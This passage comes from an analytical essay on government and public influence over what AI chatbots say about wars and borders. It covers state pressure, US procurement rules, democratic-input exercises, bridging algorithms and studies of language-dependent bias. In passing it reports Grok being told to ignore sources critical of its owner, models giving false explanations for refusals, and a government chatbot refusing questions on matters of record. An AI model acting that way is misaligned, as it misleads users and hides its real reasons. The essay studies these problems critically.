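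The results suggest that a state can get some of the silence it wants abroad without asking companies for it. They don't show that any government asked a company for anything, and none of the requests was about who controls a territory or who started a war.

### Russia, India and Turkey

Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the army. The next month a Moscow court fined the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, for refusing to remove material about the invasion. But Russian courts have little leverage over the companies behind the best-known chatbots, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia.

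In Russia, the pressure falls on domestic companies. In December 2023 the politician Sergei Mironov asked the prosecutor general to investigate an image generator from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, partly because it had produced Ukrainian flags when prompted about Donbas. Yandex's assistant, Alice, has often avoided questions about the war. An order, a phone call or the company's own caution could explain that, and outsiders can't tell which. Russia can also try to influence foreign models without any company's consent, by paying for articles that the models may learn from.

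India's best-documented demand concerned its prime minister. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. Its answer was that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Its answers to the same question about Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were more guarded. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said on X that the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

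On 1 March the ministry told companies in an advisory to get government permission before offering "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. It withdrew the requirement two weeks later, after the industry protested. Google introduced its limits on election questions in the same month, starting with India and the United States.

The complaint had some merit, since a chatbot that is blunt about one leader and evasive about two others treats them unequally. But Google acted within about a day, in response to a social media post, before any court had considered whether the answer was unlawful. Chandrasekhar had used the same method over a border in December 2022, when he told WhatsApp to correct a map of India in a promotional video and warned that platforms wanting to do business in the country must use correct maps. WhatsApp removed the video and apologized. In that case a statute backed the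 threat, so WhatsApp could at least look up what the law required.

On 9 July 2025, a Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X, about 50 according to Turkish reports, at the request of Ankara's chief prosecutor. Grok had posted insults about President Erdoğan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

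The Turkish order removed posts and did not prescribe what Grok should say in future. Grok's answers changed that week, but the order probably wasn't the reason. xAI had deleted the line about politically incorrect claims the day before the order, after the "MechaHitler" posts.

### The United States as a customer

American law gives officials much less power over what a chatbot tells the public, so the federal government has mostly used its position as a customer. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor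 that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem must pay for removing its model.

These principles would suit questions about a war quite well if applied sincerely, since a model should acknowledge when reports about a recent strike contradict each other. The order also lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results. But the only ideology it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion". The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute in New York, predicted that the order would promote censorship, because companies must satisfy an agency's own definition of truth and neutrality to win a contract.

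*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave the detailed guidance in December 2025. It requires agencies to obtain a vendor's usage policy, summary documentation and user guides, along with a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests such as matched pairs of political questions. They can ask which changes the vendor has made to comply with any other government's rules.

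The last request, for disclosure, is an unusually good idea because it could let an American agency learn that China or India had required a change to a model's answers. But the guidance doesn't ask vendors to disclose changes that US officials request, and vendors make their disclosures to the agency, not to the public. The guidance also exempts national security systems, though it encourages them to comply where practicable. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows that the guidance has reached the officials who buy AI. No public evidence shows that a company has changed an answer about a war to win a contract, though a company that sells one model to everybody would have a reason to satisfy its largest customer.

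State officials have been blunter. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might be deceptive business practices and demanded internal documents. Microsoft's Copilot had refused to rank the presidents. Such a ranking is a political judgement, so a prosecutor has no correct order to enforce.

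### Deception and the First Amendment

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, proposed a policy statement based on a similar theory (FTC, 2026). Under it, an AI company that distorts its system's output for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving its customers. The policy might cover a secret change to answers about Gaza. A company could protect itself by disclosing the change, although Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026) notes that the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to counter any contrary impression from marketing.

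Critics doubted that the problem existed. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objected that the proposal identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* pointed out that all but one of the FTC's examples were hypothetical. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, contrasted the FTC's speculation with the Oversight Board's findings, which he thought showed a real problem. This criticism is a little unfair to the FTC, since xAI had told Grok the year before to ignore sources critical of its owner.

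A more serious objection is that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, as Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. A rule that only required companies to disclose deliberate changes would largely avoid this objection. But to decide that a company had distorted an answer about the Iran war, the FTC would need its own view of the accurate answer. US forces were striking Iran in the month the FTC published the proposal. The FTC's chairman also said the final policy would advance President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI.

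The First Amendment limits all these efforts. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. It held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not use threats to suppress speech they dislike. Bailey's letters look more like threats than persuasion.

Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts agreed, officials would have much more freedom to dictate answers.

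### America.gov

A government that runs its own chatbot doesn't have to coerce anyone. The Trump administration launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 to help people find federal information and services. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok supply its answers. On the first day, its answers contradicted the president on the 2020 election, climate change and whether he could run again in 2028. They also used the name Department of Defense, a year after Trump had ordered the name Department of War.

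Many people noticed the next day that the chatbot's answers had changed, but *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that they began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When asked again about the 2020 election, the chatbot said that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both of which are matters of record.

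The next day, the chatbot's answers varied. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15 a.m., while it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time her article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers like those from the launch. The Straits Times noted that the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever that same day.

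Someone may have added an instruction and then softened it. But Gemini and Grok may also treat the same question differently, and America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours. A former federal technology official told Lotz that a question near the limit of what a model treats as too political can be answered or refused by chance. The timing on launch day makes a deliberate change plausible, but a headline saying that the White House made the chatbot stop answering claims more than the evidence shows. The agency responsible did not immediately answer her question about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot refused to reveal its instructions.

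A government has a stronger right to decide what its own website tells people than to decide what ChatGPT tells them. It may leave election history off a site about passports and benefits, as most such sites do. But America.gov describes its answers as drawn from official sources, so users may take a refusal to answer to mean that the official record is unclear. The administration's purchasing rules let an agency require Google and xAI to reveal their system prompts to it, but they don't require the agency to show its instructions to the public.

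The problem could get worse in early 2027, when the administration plans to let people complete applications, including for Medicare, through the site. Someone who needs the site for health insurance cannot switch to a competitor, and may ask the same chatbot what the government is doing in Iran.

### What European law leaves open

The European Union regulates AI companies more heavily than the United States does, but its laws contain few rules about what a chatbot must tell people. The AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to document their general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to democratic processes. None of these requirements determines whether ChatGPT describes Crimea as occupied.

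The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to public debate. OpenAI reported more than 100 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. The Act also has a crisis procedure, which lawmakers added after Russia invaded Ukraine. If a war seriously threatens public security in the EU, the European Commission can require the largest services to take action for up to three months. The Commission must publish its decision, and the company chooses the measures. These safeguards would suit an emergency correction to a chatbot's answers, although the Commission would probably be wary of testing the procedure's limits.

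The most direct restriction comes from sanctions. In March 2022 EU governments banned anyone from broadcasting the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik or helping to distribute their content. The Commission told Google by email that the ban also covered search results, and Google published the email in an open database of takedown requests. RT's French branch challenged the ban in the EU's General Court and lost that July.

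A chatbot that summarizes an RT article may be helping to distribute it, but the ban was written before ChatGPT existed, and it is unclear how it applies to chatbots. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found in 2025 that leading chatbots still cited sanctioned Russian outlets when answering questions about the war. The ban covers only content from sanctioned outlets, so a chatbot may still explain Russia's position using other sources. This makes it milder than China's restriction, which forbids a conclusion regardless of the source.

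### Wars that cross the border

The democratic argument is weakest when a law affects people who had no vote on it. A Russian law that requires phones in Moscow to show Crimea as Russian decides a question about Ukrainians' homes, and Ukrainians can't vote in Duma elections. A majority of Indian voters may legitimately decide what Indian passports and schoolbooks show, but Pakistanis and many Kashmiris dispute the border, and a vote in India can't settle who is entitled to vote on where it lies.

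Localization contains this problem only if restrictions stay within the country that demands them. The Oversight Board's results suggest that restrictions, or habits that resemble them, can reach users in other countries through the model itself. A company that fine-tunes its model to satisfy China would probably also change the answers users get in Canada, unless it maintained separate models.

A government at war is a party to the dispute it wants to settle. It may know more than anyone about a strike that its own forces carried out, but it also has the strongest motive to misdescribe the strike. Courts don't let litigants decide their own cases, and the same caution should apply when a defence ministry asks an AI company to correct the number of civilian deaths. This includes democracies, where voters may reward a government for a flattering account of the war, particularly while their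 own soldiers are dying in it.

Governments have legitimate secrets in wartime, such as where troops are moving. A temporary order to withhold those locations protects people without requiring anyone to say something false. The need for such secrecy does not justify ordering a chatbot to deny an air strike that has happened.

Secrecy makes government influence on AI answers harder to correct. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows the difficulty even in a country with strong protections for speech. The plaintiffs claimed that US officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they could not show that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, had probably caused the harm. The plaintiffs had thousands of pages of emails as evidence, while someone who suspects that a government changed an AI's answer about Gaza would usually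 have only the answer itself.

### When an order is better than a request

The demands differ most in whether anyone can challenge them. In the table, the effects are those that outsiders can observe.

| Demand | Form | Route of challenge | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia on Apple's maps, 2019 | Law, after months of lobbying | Russian courts, in theory | Crimea became Russian for users in Russia |
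| China's rules on AI | Law | Hardly any | DeepSeek's answers fit the official line on Taiwan |
| India on Gemini, 2024 | Public threat, then an advisory | No formal order to challenge | Google said it had addressed the issue |
| Turkey on Grok, 2025 | Court order | Appeal to a higher court | Posts blocked; later answers unclear |
| US purchasing rules | Contract condition | Contract disputes, or not selling | None documented |
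| Missouri's letters, 2025 | Threat of legal action | US courts | None known |
| America.gov, 2026 | Government's own service | None known | Refusals came and went; cause unknown |
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | Law | EU courts, which RT's French branch tried | Unclear for chatbots |

A legal order is better than an informal request when the government publishes it with reasons, it states exactly what it covers, and a court that the government doesn't control can overturn it. The EU's ban meets these conditions fairly well. The governments that adopted it support Ukraine, but they gave their reasons in public and had to defend them before judges. Turkey's order at least identified particular posts. Google's treatment of the question about Modi does worse, even though India is much freer than China, because nobody had to prove that Gemini's answer was illegal.

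But a restriction isn't justified just because it is legal. The main human rights treaty on free expression, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, allows restrictions only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for a purpose such as national security or other people's rights. Laws that punish criticism of a government fail this test, as the Oversight Board notes. A dictatorship can meet every formal requirement by writing its demands down. China's rule on Taiwan, for example, is public and precise, but it still suppresses an ordinary political opinion.

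Some informal requests are also harmless. Ukraine's embassy in Washington complained about Apple's map in a public tweet, which anyone could read and dispute, and the embassy had no power to punish Apple. A government that sends a company satellite images of a bombed hospital and also publishes them is acting as a good source would, and the company should check the images as it would check anyone else's evidence. Requests become a problem when they are private or carry a threat, because the company may then be responding to something other than the evidence.

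Since companies will receive both kinds, the Oversight Board wants them to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to after release. It also wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or informal pressure has influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. There is precedent for such disclosure, as Google already reports government requests to remove search results. The notice to users would have to come from the company's records, because the models in the Board's test sometimes gave false explanations for their refusals.

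A notice of this kind makes some compliance acceptable, such as declining to draw a map that Indian law forbids. It doesn't make it acceptable to obey a law that requires the chatbot to state as fact that Crimea chose Russia freely, because the statement would still be false. A company that receives such an order can fight it in court, stop answering questions on the subject in that country and say why, or leave the market. If the order also forbids the company to tell users that the order exists, only fighting it in court or leaving the market remains honest.

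## The view that the public should decide

A fourth view is that the public should decide. Companies and governments make decisions on behalf of the people who read an AI's answers, and rarely ask them first. What ChatGPT tells millions of people about Crimea or Gaza can affect how they vote and how they treat refugees. On this view, they should therefore have a say in it, and the people of Crimea and Gaza have an even stronger claim.

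This view also rests on an argument about authority. If a company asks a random sample of people for a rule and follows it, critics can't easily accuse the company of choosing the rule to protect its sales. Supporters want judgements that people reach after hearing the evidence and each other's arguments, whereas an opinion poll records what people think before they have considered a problem. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI should follow principles that people widely regard as fair, and that the process for choosing them should give nobody an arbitrary advantage.

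### Americans write rules for answers about wars

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public set rules for AI "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). One of the winning teams asked people how an AI should answer questions about wars. The exercise involved 1,600 Americans and took about two weeks, and recruitment cost $9,651 (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023).

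First, 300 people learned about the issue, wrote suggestions and voted on each other's. The team scored each suggestion by its support among the demographic group that liked it least, so a suggestion with 90% support among Democrats and 50% among Republicans scored no higher than 50%. GPT-4 turned the best-scoring suggestions into draft clauses, and the team selected some of them. Experts revised the draft, another 300 people commented on it, and 1,000 more voted on the final version.

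Overall, 81% supported the guidelines, including at least 75% of every age, gender, religious, racial, educational and party group. One clause, which 92% supported, calls for regular updates "with changes transparently and promptly communicated". Google's unannounced block on questions about Israel and Palestine would have violated this clause. Under other clauses, the AI should prefer verified facts to opinions (86% support), avoid taking sides (84%) and mention relevant international law and rulings (78%).

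Some of the public's rules differ from OpenAI's. Under the Model Spec, a user can ask ChatGPT for the best argument for Russia's side. The public's guidelines forbid persuasive arguments that justify violence, even when the user wants them for both sides. This clause had 88% support. Read strictly, the clause would stop a student from getting help with a debate speech defending Ukraine's military resistance.

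The guidelines don't mention any specific war or settle whether to write "occupied" or "disputed". They also leave open what the AI should do when it can't both avoid taking sides and report verified facts that one side denies. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks for consensus and doesn't handle decisions that someone has to make without consensus. They divided participants by party and religion, but not by which side they supported in any war, so 81% support doesn't show that supporters of opposing sides would agree.

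OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that OpenAI set up a team to collect public input and build it into its models, but mentions no decision to adopt these guidelines. It also describes two problems that matter for wars. Many of the grant teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. In each session, Konya's team also found a small group who thought it was always wrong to restrict what an AI could answer, and this group lost to the majority.

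### What other exercises asked, and what changed

Anthropic went further by training a model on rules that members of the public had written. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it recruited 1,002 American adults, who contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275. They then used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72% support in both groups.

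The legal article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication partly addresses this objection, because it prevents the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one. But a minority within either group can still be outvoted, and people with family in a war zone would probably be a very small minority in a sample of Americans.

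The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules and performed equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer, which may not be an improvement for someone asking about a massacre. The researchers also removed the statement "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because a written principle can't supply a model with news, though this was perhaps the statement most relevant to a war. In March 2024 Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

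Meta held a Community Forum on AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023. Its 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human or use past conversations, as long as users know about it. No public evidence connects the forum to a change in what Meta's chatbot tells people about a war.

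In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. They didn't review the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on objectivity and lower on political content. After an internal review, OpenAI accepted some of the changes that the results suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants to check the final proposals or give them a vote on the outcome, so OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a large claim when it presents such work as helping to "keep humanity in control" of AI.

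OpenAI published more of the data in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) compiles the criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. In a follow-up with 982 people, scores based on these criteria correctly predicted a little over 60% of the time which of two answers a person would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers offer the criteria as a tool for studying disagreement and warn that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

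At least one of the prompts concerned a former border. A version of the data called *coval world prefs* includes a question about outside influences on the fall of the Berlin Wall, with an instruction to focus on Eastern Bloc perspectives. Fifteen people ranked four answers by which would be best for the world. They preferred, by a small margin, one that credited Marxist movements and affirmed "the necessity of revolutionary upheaval". A plainer answer about Mikhail Gorbachev's policies came third. Some participants may have rewarded the answer that best followed the instruction, but a company shouldn't use such a ranking to decide what happened in 1989.

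The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues reached more countries than any of the company exercises. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that six rounds in 2025 involved more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. Participants strongly favoured transparency, explanation and a way to seek redress. Organizations including Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings, mainly to decide what to test. The project doesn't identify a particular answer that changed as a result. However, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, which is awkward for the view that the public should decide.

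| Exercise | Participants | What followed | War or border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on wars, 2023 | 1,600 Americans | No reported adoption | Wars in general, none by name |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | A research model, and one principle for Claude 3 | None known |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | No known change to answers about wars | None known |
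| Collective alignment, 2025, and CoVal, 2026 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, then 982 in the follow-up | Some changes to the Model Spec | At least one prompt, on the Berlin Wall |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | Partners used the findings in planning tests | None known |

People raise current wars when researchers let them choose the subject. In the *prism alignment* data from late 2023, a participant asked several models which side they took between Israel and the Palestinians, then rated the answers. But the project collected individual ratings, and participants weren't asked to agree on a rule. No company seems to have asked a representative group how its AI should describe a particular current war or disputed border and then followed the group's decision.

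### How bridging works

Simple voting works badly on a divisive subject, because the larger camp can win every time. Bridging methods instead reward agreement across camps. Scoring by the least supportive group, as in the war exercise, is one version, and Anthropic's multiplication is another. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate them.

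Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, give the formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The overall mean reflects how readily people rate notes as helpful in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous one rater is. The rater and the note each have a factor that represents viewpoint, and the predicted rating goes up when the two factors have the same sign and down when they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't account for, and X uses it as the note's score.

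Suppose that four people rate two statements about a war. Earlier ratings have given two supporters of Ukraine a factor of +1 and two supporters of Russia a factor of −1. The overall mean is 0.5, and all four are equally generous, so their intercepts are 0. The first statement is "A Russian missile hit the hospital". Ukraine's supporters rate it 1 and Russia's supporters rate it 0. The second is "This photo shows a different hospital, in 2016", which all four rate 1. These values fit the ratings exactly:

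| Statement | Note intercept | Note factor | Prediction for Ukraine's supporters | Prediction for Russia's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian missile | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 | 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 |
| Old photo | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + (1 × 0) = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + (−1 × 0) = 1 |

The viewpoint term fully explains the ratings of the first statement, so that statement's intercept stays at 0. Raising the intercept to 0.5 and dropping the factor would predict that everyone approved, but the two supporters of Russia did not. Viewpoint can't explain why both camps approved of the second statement, so that statement's intercept has to rise. X's documentation gives a basic threshold of about 0.4 for showing a note, and only the second statement passes it. In practice, the software also shrinks all these numbers towards zero, and the pilot version required at least five ratings.

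Bridging measures whether people who usually disagree find a statement helpful. It doesn't measure whether the statement is true, so the calculation would be the same if investigators had proved that the missile was Russian, and a false statement that flattered both camps would score well.

A note's score also depends on which disagreement the factors represent. All participants in the original pilot were in the United States, where the main division was probably between left and right. If American conservatives and liberals both liked a note about Taiwan, its score could rise even if nobody from Taiwan or China had rated it.

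### How bridging performs on conflicts

There is little evidence on wars, and it is discouraging. In October 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 250 popular posts on X that contained false or unsupported claims about the Israel-Hamas war. Only 79, or 32%, had a Community Note.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger share of notes were about war from late 2023. It also reviewed earlier research, which found that accurate notes were less likely to appear the more polarizing their subject was. It cites a report on the 2024 US election by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, which found that X never showed users 74% of the accurate notes. The same problem would probably arise in a war where each side denies the other's evidence, since a correct note can have no chance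 of approval from both sides.

Bridging is also slow. One study in the review found that a note took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post had reached about 80% of its audience. But in experiments, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the post, and contributors' judgements often matched those of professional fact-checkers.

An AI company could therefore use bridging to choose between two accurate wordings, or to find a description of Israel's objection to "occupied" that both sides consider fair. It shouldn't use bridging to decide whether to mention an established fact, because each side could then remove facts by rating them unhelpful.

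### Who counts as the public

Every exercise had to define its public before anyone could vote, and in a vote about a war, that definition may determine the result. If the public is the citizens of the countries at war and each person has one vote, Russians outnumber Ukrainians by more than three to one. If it is the current residents of the disputed territory, the result depends on who has fled and who has moved in. Many Ukrainians and Crimean Tatars left Crimea after 2014, while Russians settled there, so a vote of current residents would reward the annexation. Including refugees would partly correct this, but someone would still have to decide whether their children count.

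A company might prefer to ask all its users. They receive the answers, and most have no direct stake in a particular war, which could make them fairer but also indifferent. A user in Brazil loses little if ChatGPT misdescribes Donetsk. Users in the largest markets would also outvote everyone else, and asking only users would leave out people who are affected by the answers but have no access to the AI.

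Even a well-defined public may be hard to reach. OpenAI's 2025 participants had to read English. Most of the earlier grant teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access, and some found that online recruits were unusually optimistic about AI. In Russia, where criticizing the war can lead to prison, participants may not give honest answers to a foreign company. These obstacles do not always prevent consultation. The UN held an online dialogue with 1,000 Libyans using the same general approach as Konya and colleagues, though people sheltering in Gaza have more urgent concerns than taking part in a consultation about ChatGPT's wording.

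The best compromise is probably to count each group's support separately. A panel could reserve places for people from each side, for refugees and for users elsewhere, and adopt a rule only if it has substantial support in every group. This stops the largest population from dominating, but it also gives each group a veto. That is tolerable for general rules, but no group should be able to veto a statement of fact.

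### Facts and organized capture

A vote can't change who killed civilians in Bucha or what the International Court of Justice decided. The American participants seem to have accepted this, since they told the AI in their guidelines to rely on evidence and mention relevant rulings.

That leaves many questions the public can legitimately decide, such as how much legal background an ordinary answer should include, whether a map should show control and sovereignty separately, and how prominently an AI should warn users that a report is unverified. These questions are about what readers need, and a company's engineers have no special expertise in them.

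Organized groups will try to influence any process that matters. An open website is easy to flood, and governments that already pay for propaganda could pay for votes. Bridging offers some protection, but organized groups can also use it to block notes. In simulations that Mohammadi and colleagues describe, even a small share of biased or careless raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Choosing participants at random is safer, because a campaign can't simply send its supporters.

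Random selection doesn't stop the organizers from influencing the result, though, because they choose the questions, the background material and the experts. A briefing on Gaza that starts its account in October 2023 would probably lead to different rules from one that starts in 1948. Konya's team recruited experts through personal contacts and typically selected 7 to 15 clauses from the 30 or 40 that GPT-4 produced. The team warns that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the legitimacy of the process.

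Organizers can also hide disagreement by offering too few choices. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the answers of 21 AI models. If a company asks people to rank four answers from similar models, many participants may not see the answer they want. Both sides in a war should therefore be able to propose questions and answers, and the organizers should publish any they reject.

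### Rules in advance, and standing panels

Supporters of public authority can reply that the public should set the rules and leave individual answers to the company, much as voters choose lawmakers without deciding court cases. This answers the objection about facts, because a panel would decide how an AI should treat disputed evidence, while investigators would determine what the evidence shows. It also reduces the problem of speed, since a two-week process is too slow for a question about last night's strike but fast enough for a rule that will last a year.

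However, the rules must be specific enough to constrain the company. "Do not take sides" leaves it almost as free as before. A panel could instead consider an unnamed case in which one state controls a region, most governments recognize another state's claim, and no court has ruled. The panel would decide whether the AI should name the region's legal owner, describe the dispute or do both. Participants would probably guess that the case resembles Crimea, but they would know that their answer also had to work for conflicts in which they favoured the other side.

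To handle new situations, a company could keep a standing panel whose members already understand the subject. Since 2019, the German-speaking part of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council that chooses topics for larger citizens' assemblies. The Collective Intelligence Project planned to make Global Dialogues permanent in 2026 and to follow the same participants over time. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, companies and governments can already submit questions, so one of them could ask about a disputed border.

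A standing panel could review an emergency change within days and either confirm it or tell the company to reverse it. Regular meetings would also show whether a rule still had support after anger about an attack had faded. But its members would be easier to bribe or threaten than people who meet once, particularly if their relatives live under one of the governments involved. The panel would need to replace members regularly and protect their identities, which would make it harder for outsiders to check who is deciding.

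The company would also have to commit in advance to following the panel's decisions. It could reject only those that were false or unlawful, and it would have to publish its reasons each time. OpenAI and Anthropic made no such commitment in their exercises. Without one, a company can follow the public's advice only when convenient and still call the result democratic.

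## Whether an unadjusted answer, or no answer, is neutral

If an AI's answer already favours one side in a war, leaving it unadjusted is also a choice, and a company that knows about the slant needs a reason to keep it. Arguments about who may change an AI's answers often treat the unadjusted answer as neutral, which would mean that only changes need justifying. The FTC's proposed policy on AI and deception leans towards this view, since a company can only "distort" an answer that was undistorted to begin with.

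Even an unadjusted answer reflects choices the company made before release, when it selected the text its model learned from and fine-tuned the model on the kinds of answers it preferred. "Unadjusted" means only that the company hasn't deliberately changed the answer since release. The answer may still be good, but the lack of later changes is not evidence that it is fair.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

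Chupilkin's study, which found a gap between answers in Ukrainian and Russian, is the broadest test of unadjusted answers about a war. It used twenty statements in ten opposing pairs. In one pair, the first statement blames the full-scale war on NATO's expansion and the second blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. In another, the first calls Western sanctions unjustified and the second calls them justified. The three models rated each statement ten times in each language, giving 67,200 responses. The models had no system prompt, so their ratings are about as close to unadjusted answers as an outsider can get.

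Chupilkin subtracted the models' average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from their average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, so a negative balance favours Ukraine. The balance was negative in every language, but its size varied a lot: −70.49 in Ukrainian, −53.87 in Swedish, −44.97 in Russian and −42.72 in Mandarin. Support for Ukraine was weakest in Sango, a national language of the Central African Republic, at −27.31.

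He then gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared the results with what its people and government think of the war. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Compared with | Countries | Correlation with a more Russia-leaning balance |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable views of Russia in a 2024 Pew survey | 35 | 0.569 |
| Abstaining or voting against Ukraine's side on six UN resolutions | 183 | 0.384 |
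| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the economy | 41 | −0.707 |

Where answers in a country's languages leaned more toward Russia, its people tended to think better of Russia and its government tended to give Ukraine less support. The pattern appeared in all three models and held when any one pair of statements was removed.

The study has several limits. Chupilkin chose the statements himself and did not publish his plan for the study before collecting the data. A program translated the statements, and the automatic checks can't establish that they mean the same thing in Sango as in Swedish. He suggests that propaganda in the training text may explain the pattern, but he did not trace any answer to that text.

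Part of this may also be because a model that understands a language poorly gives ratings closer to the middle of the scale, which would shrink the balance and look like sympathy for Russia. This could explain the result for Sango, but it is a poor explanation for Russian and Mandarin, which both have a great deal of text online.

The test also can't show which language produced the better answers, since most of the statements are political judgements. A balance of zero would not be neutral either, because international law supports Ukraine's side on some of the statements. But the evidence about the war is the same whatever language someone asks in, so something other than the evidence must have changed the ratings.

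Tests on China gave similar results. According to *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models, including those built outside China, were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English. Where a model was built may also matter. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) tested five older models, most of them small. Their answers to factual questions mostly followed the language of the question, but their answers on East Asian disputes, such as the one between South Korea and Japan over the Dokdo or Takeshima islands, increasingly reflected where the model came from.

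### Death tolls in Arabic and Hebrew

The language of a question can change ChatGPT's answers on matters of fact, such as death tolls, and not only on matters of judgement. The political scientist Christoph Steinert and the physicist Daniel Kazenwadel repeatedly asked ChatGPT how many people had died in 50 randomly chosen airstrikes. The University of Zurich's *User Language Distorts ChatGPT Information on Armed Conflicts* reports that ChatGPT's estimates were 34% higher on average in Arabic than in Hebrew. When asked about Israeli attacks on Gaza, ChatGPT mentioned child deaths six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew.

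ChatGPT likewise gave higher numbers for Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets when asked in Kurdish than when asked in Turkish. It was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened when asked in the attacker's language.

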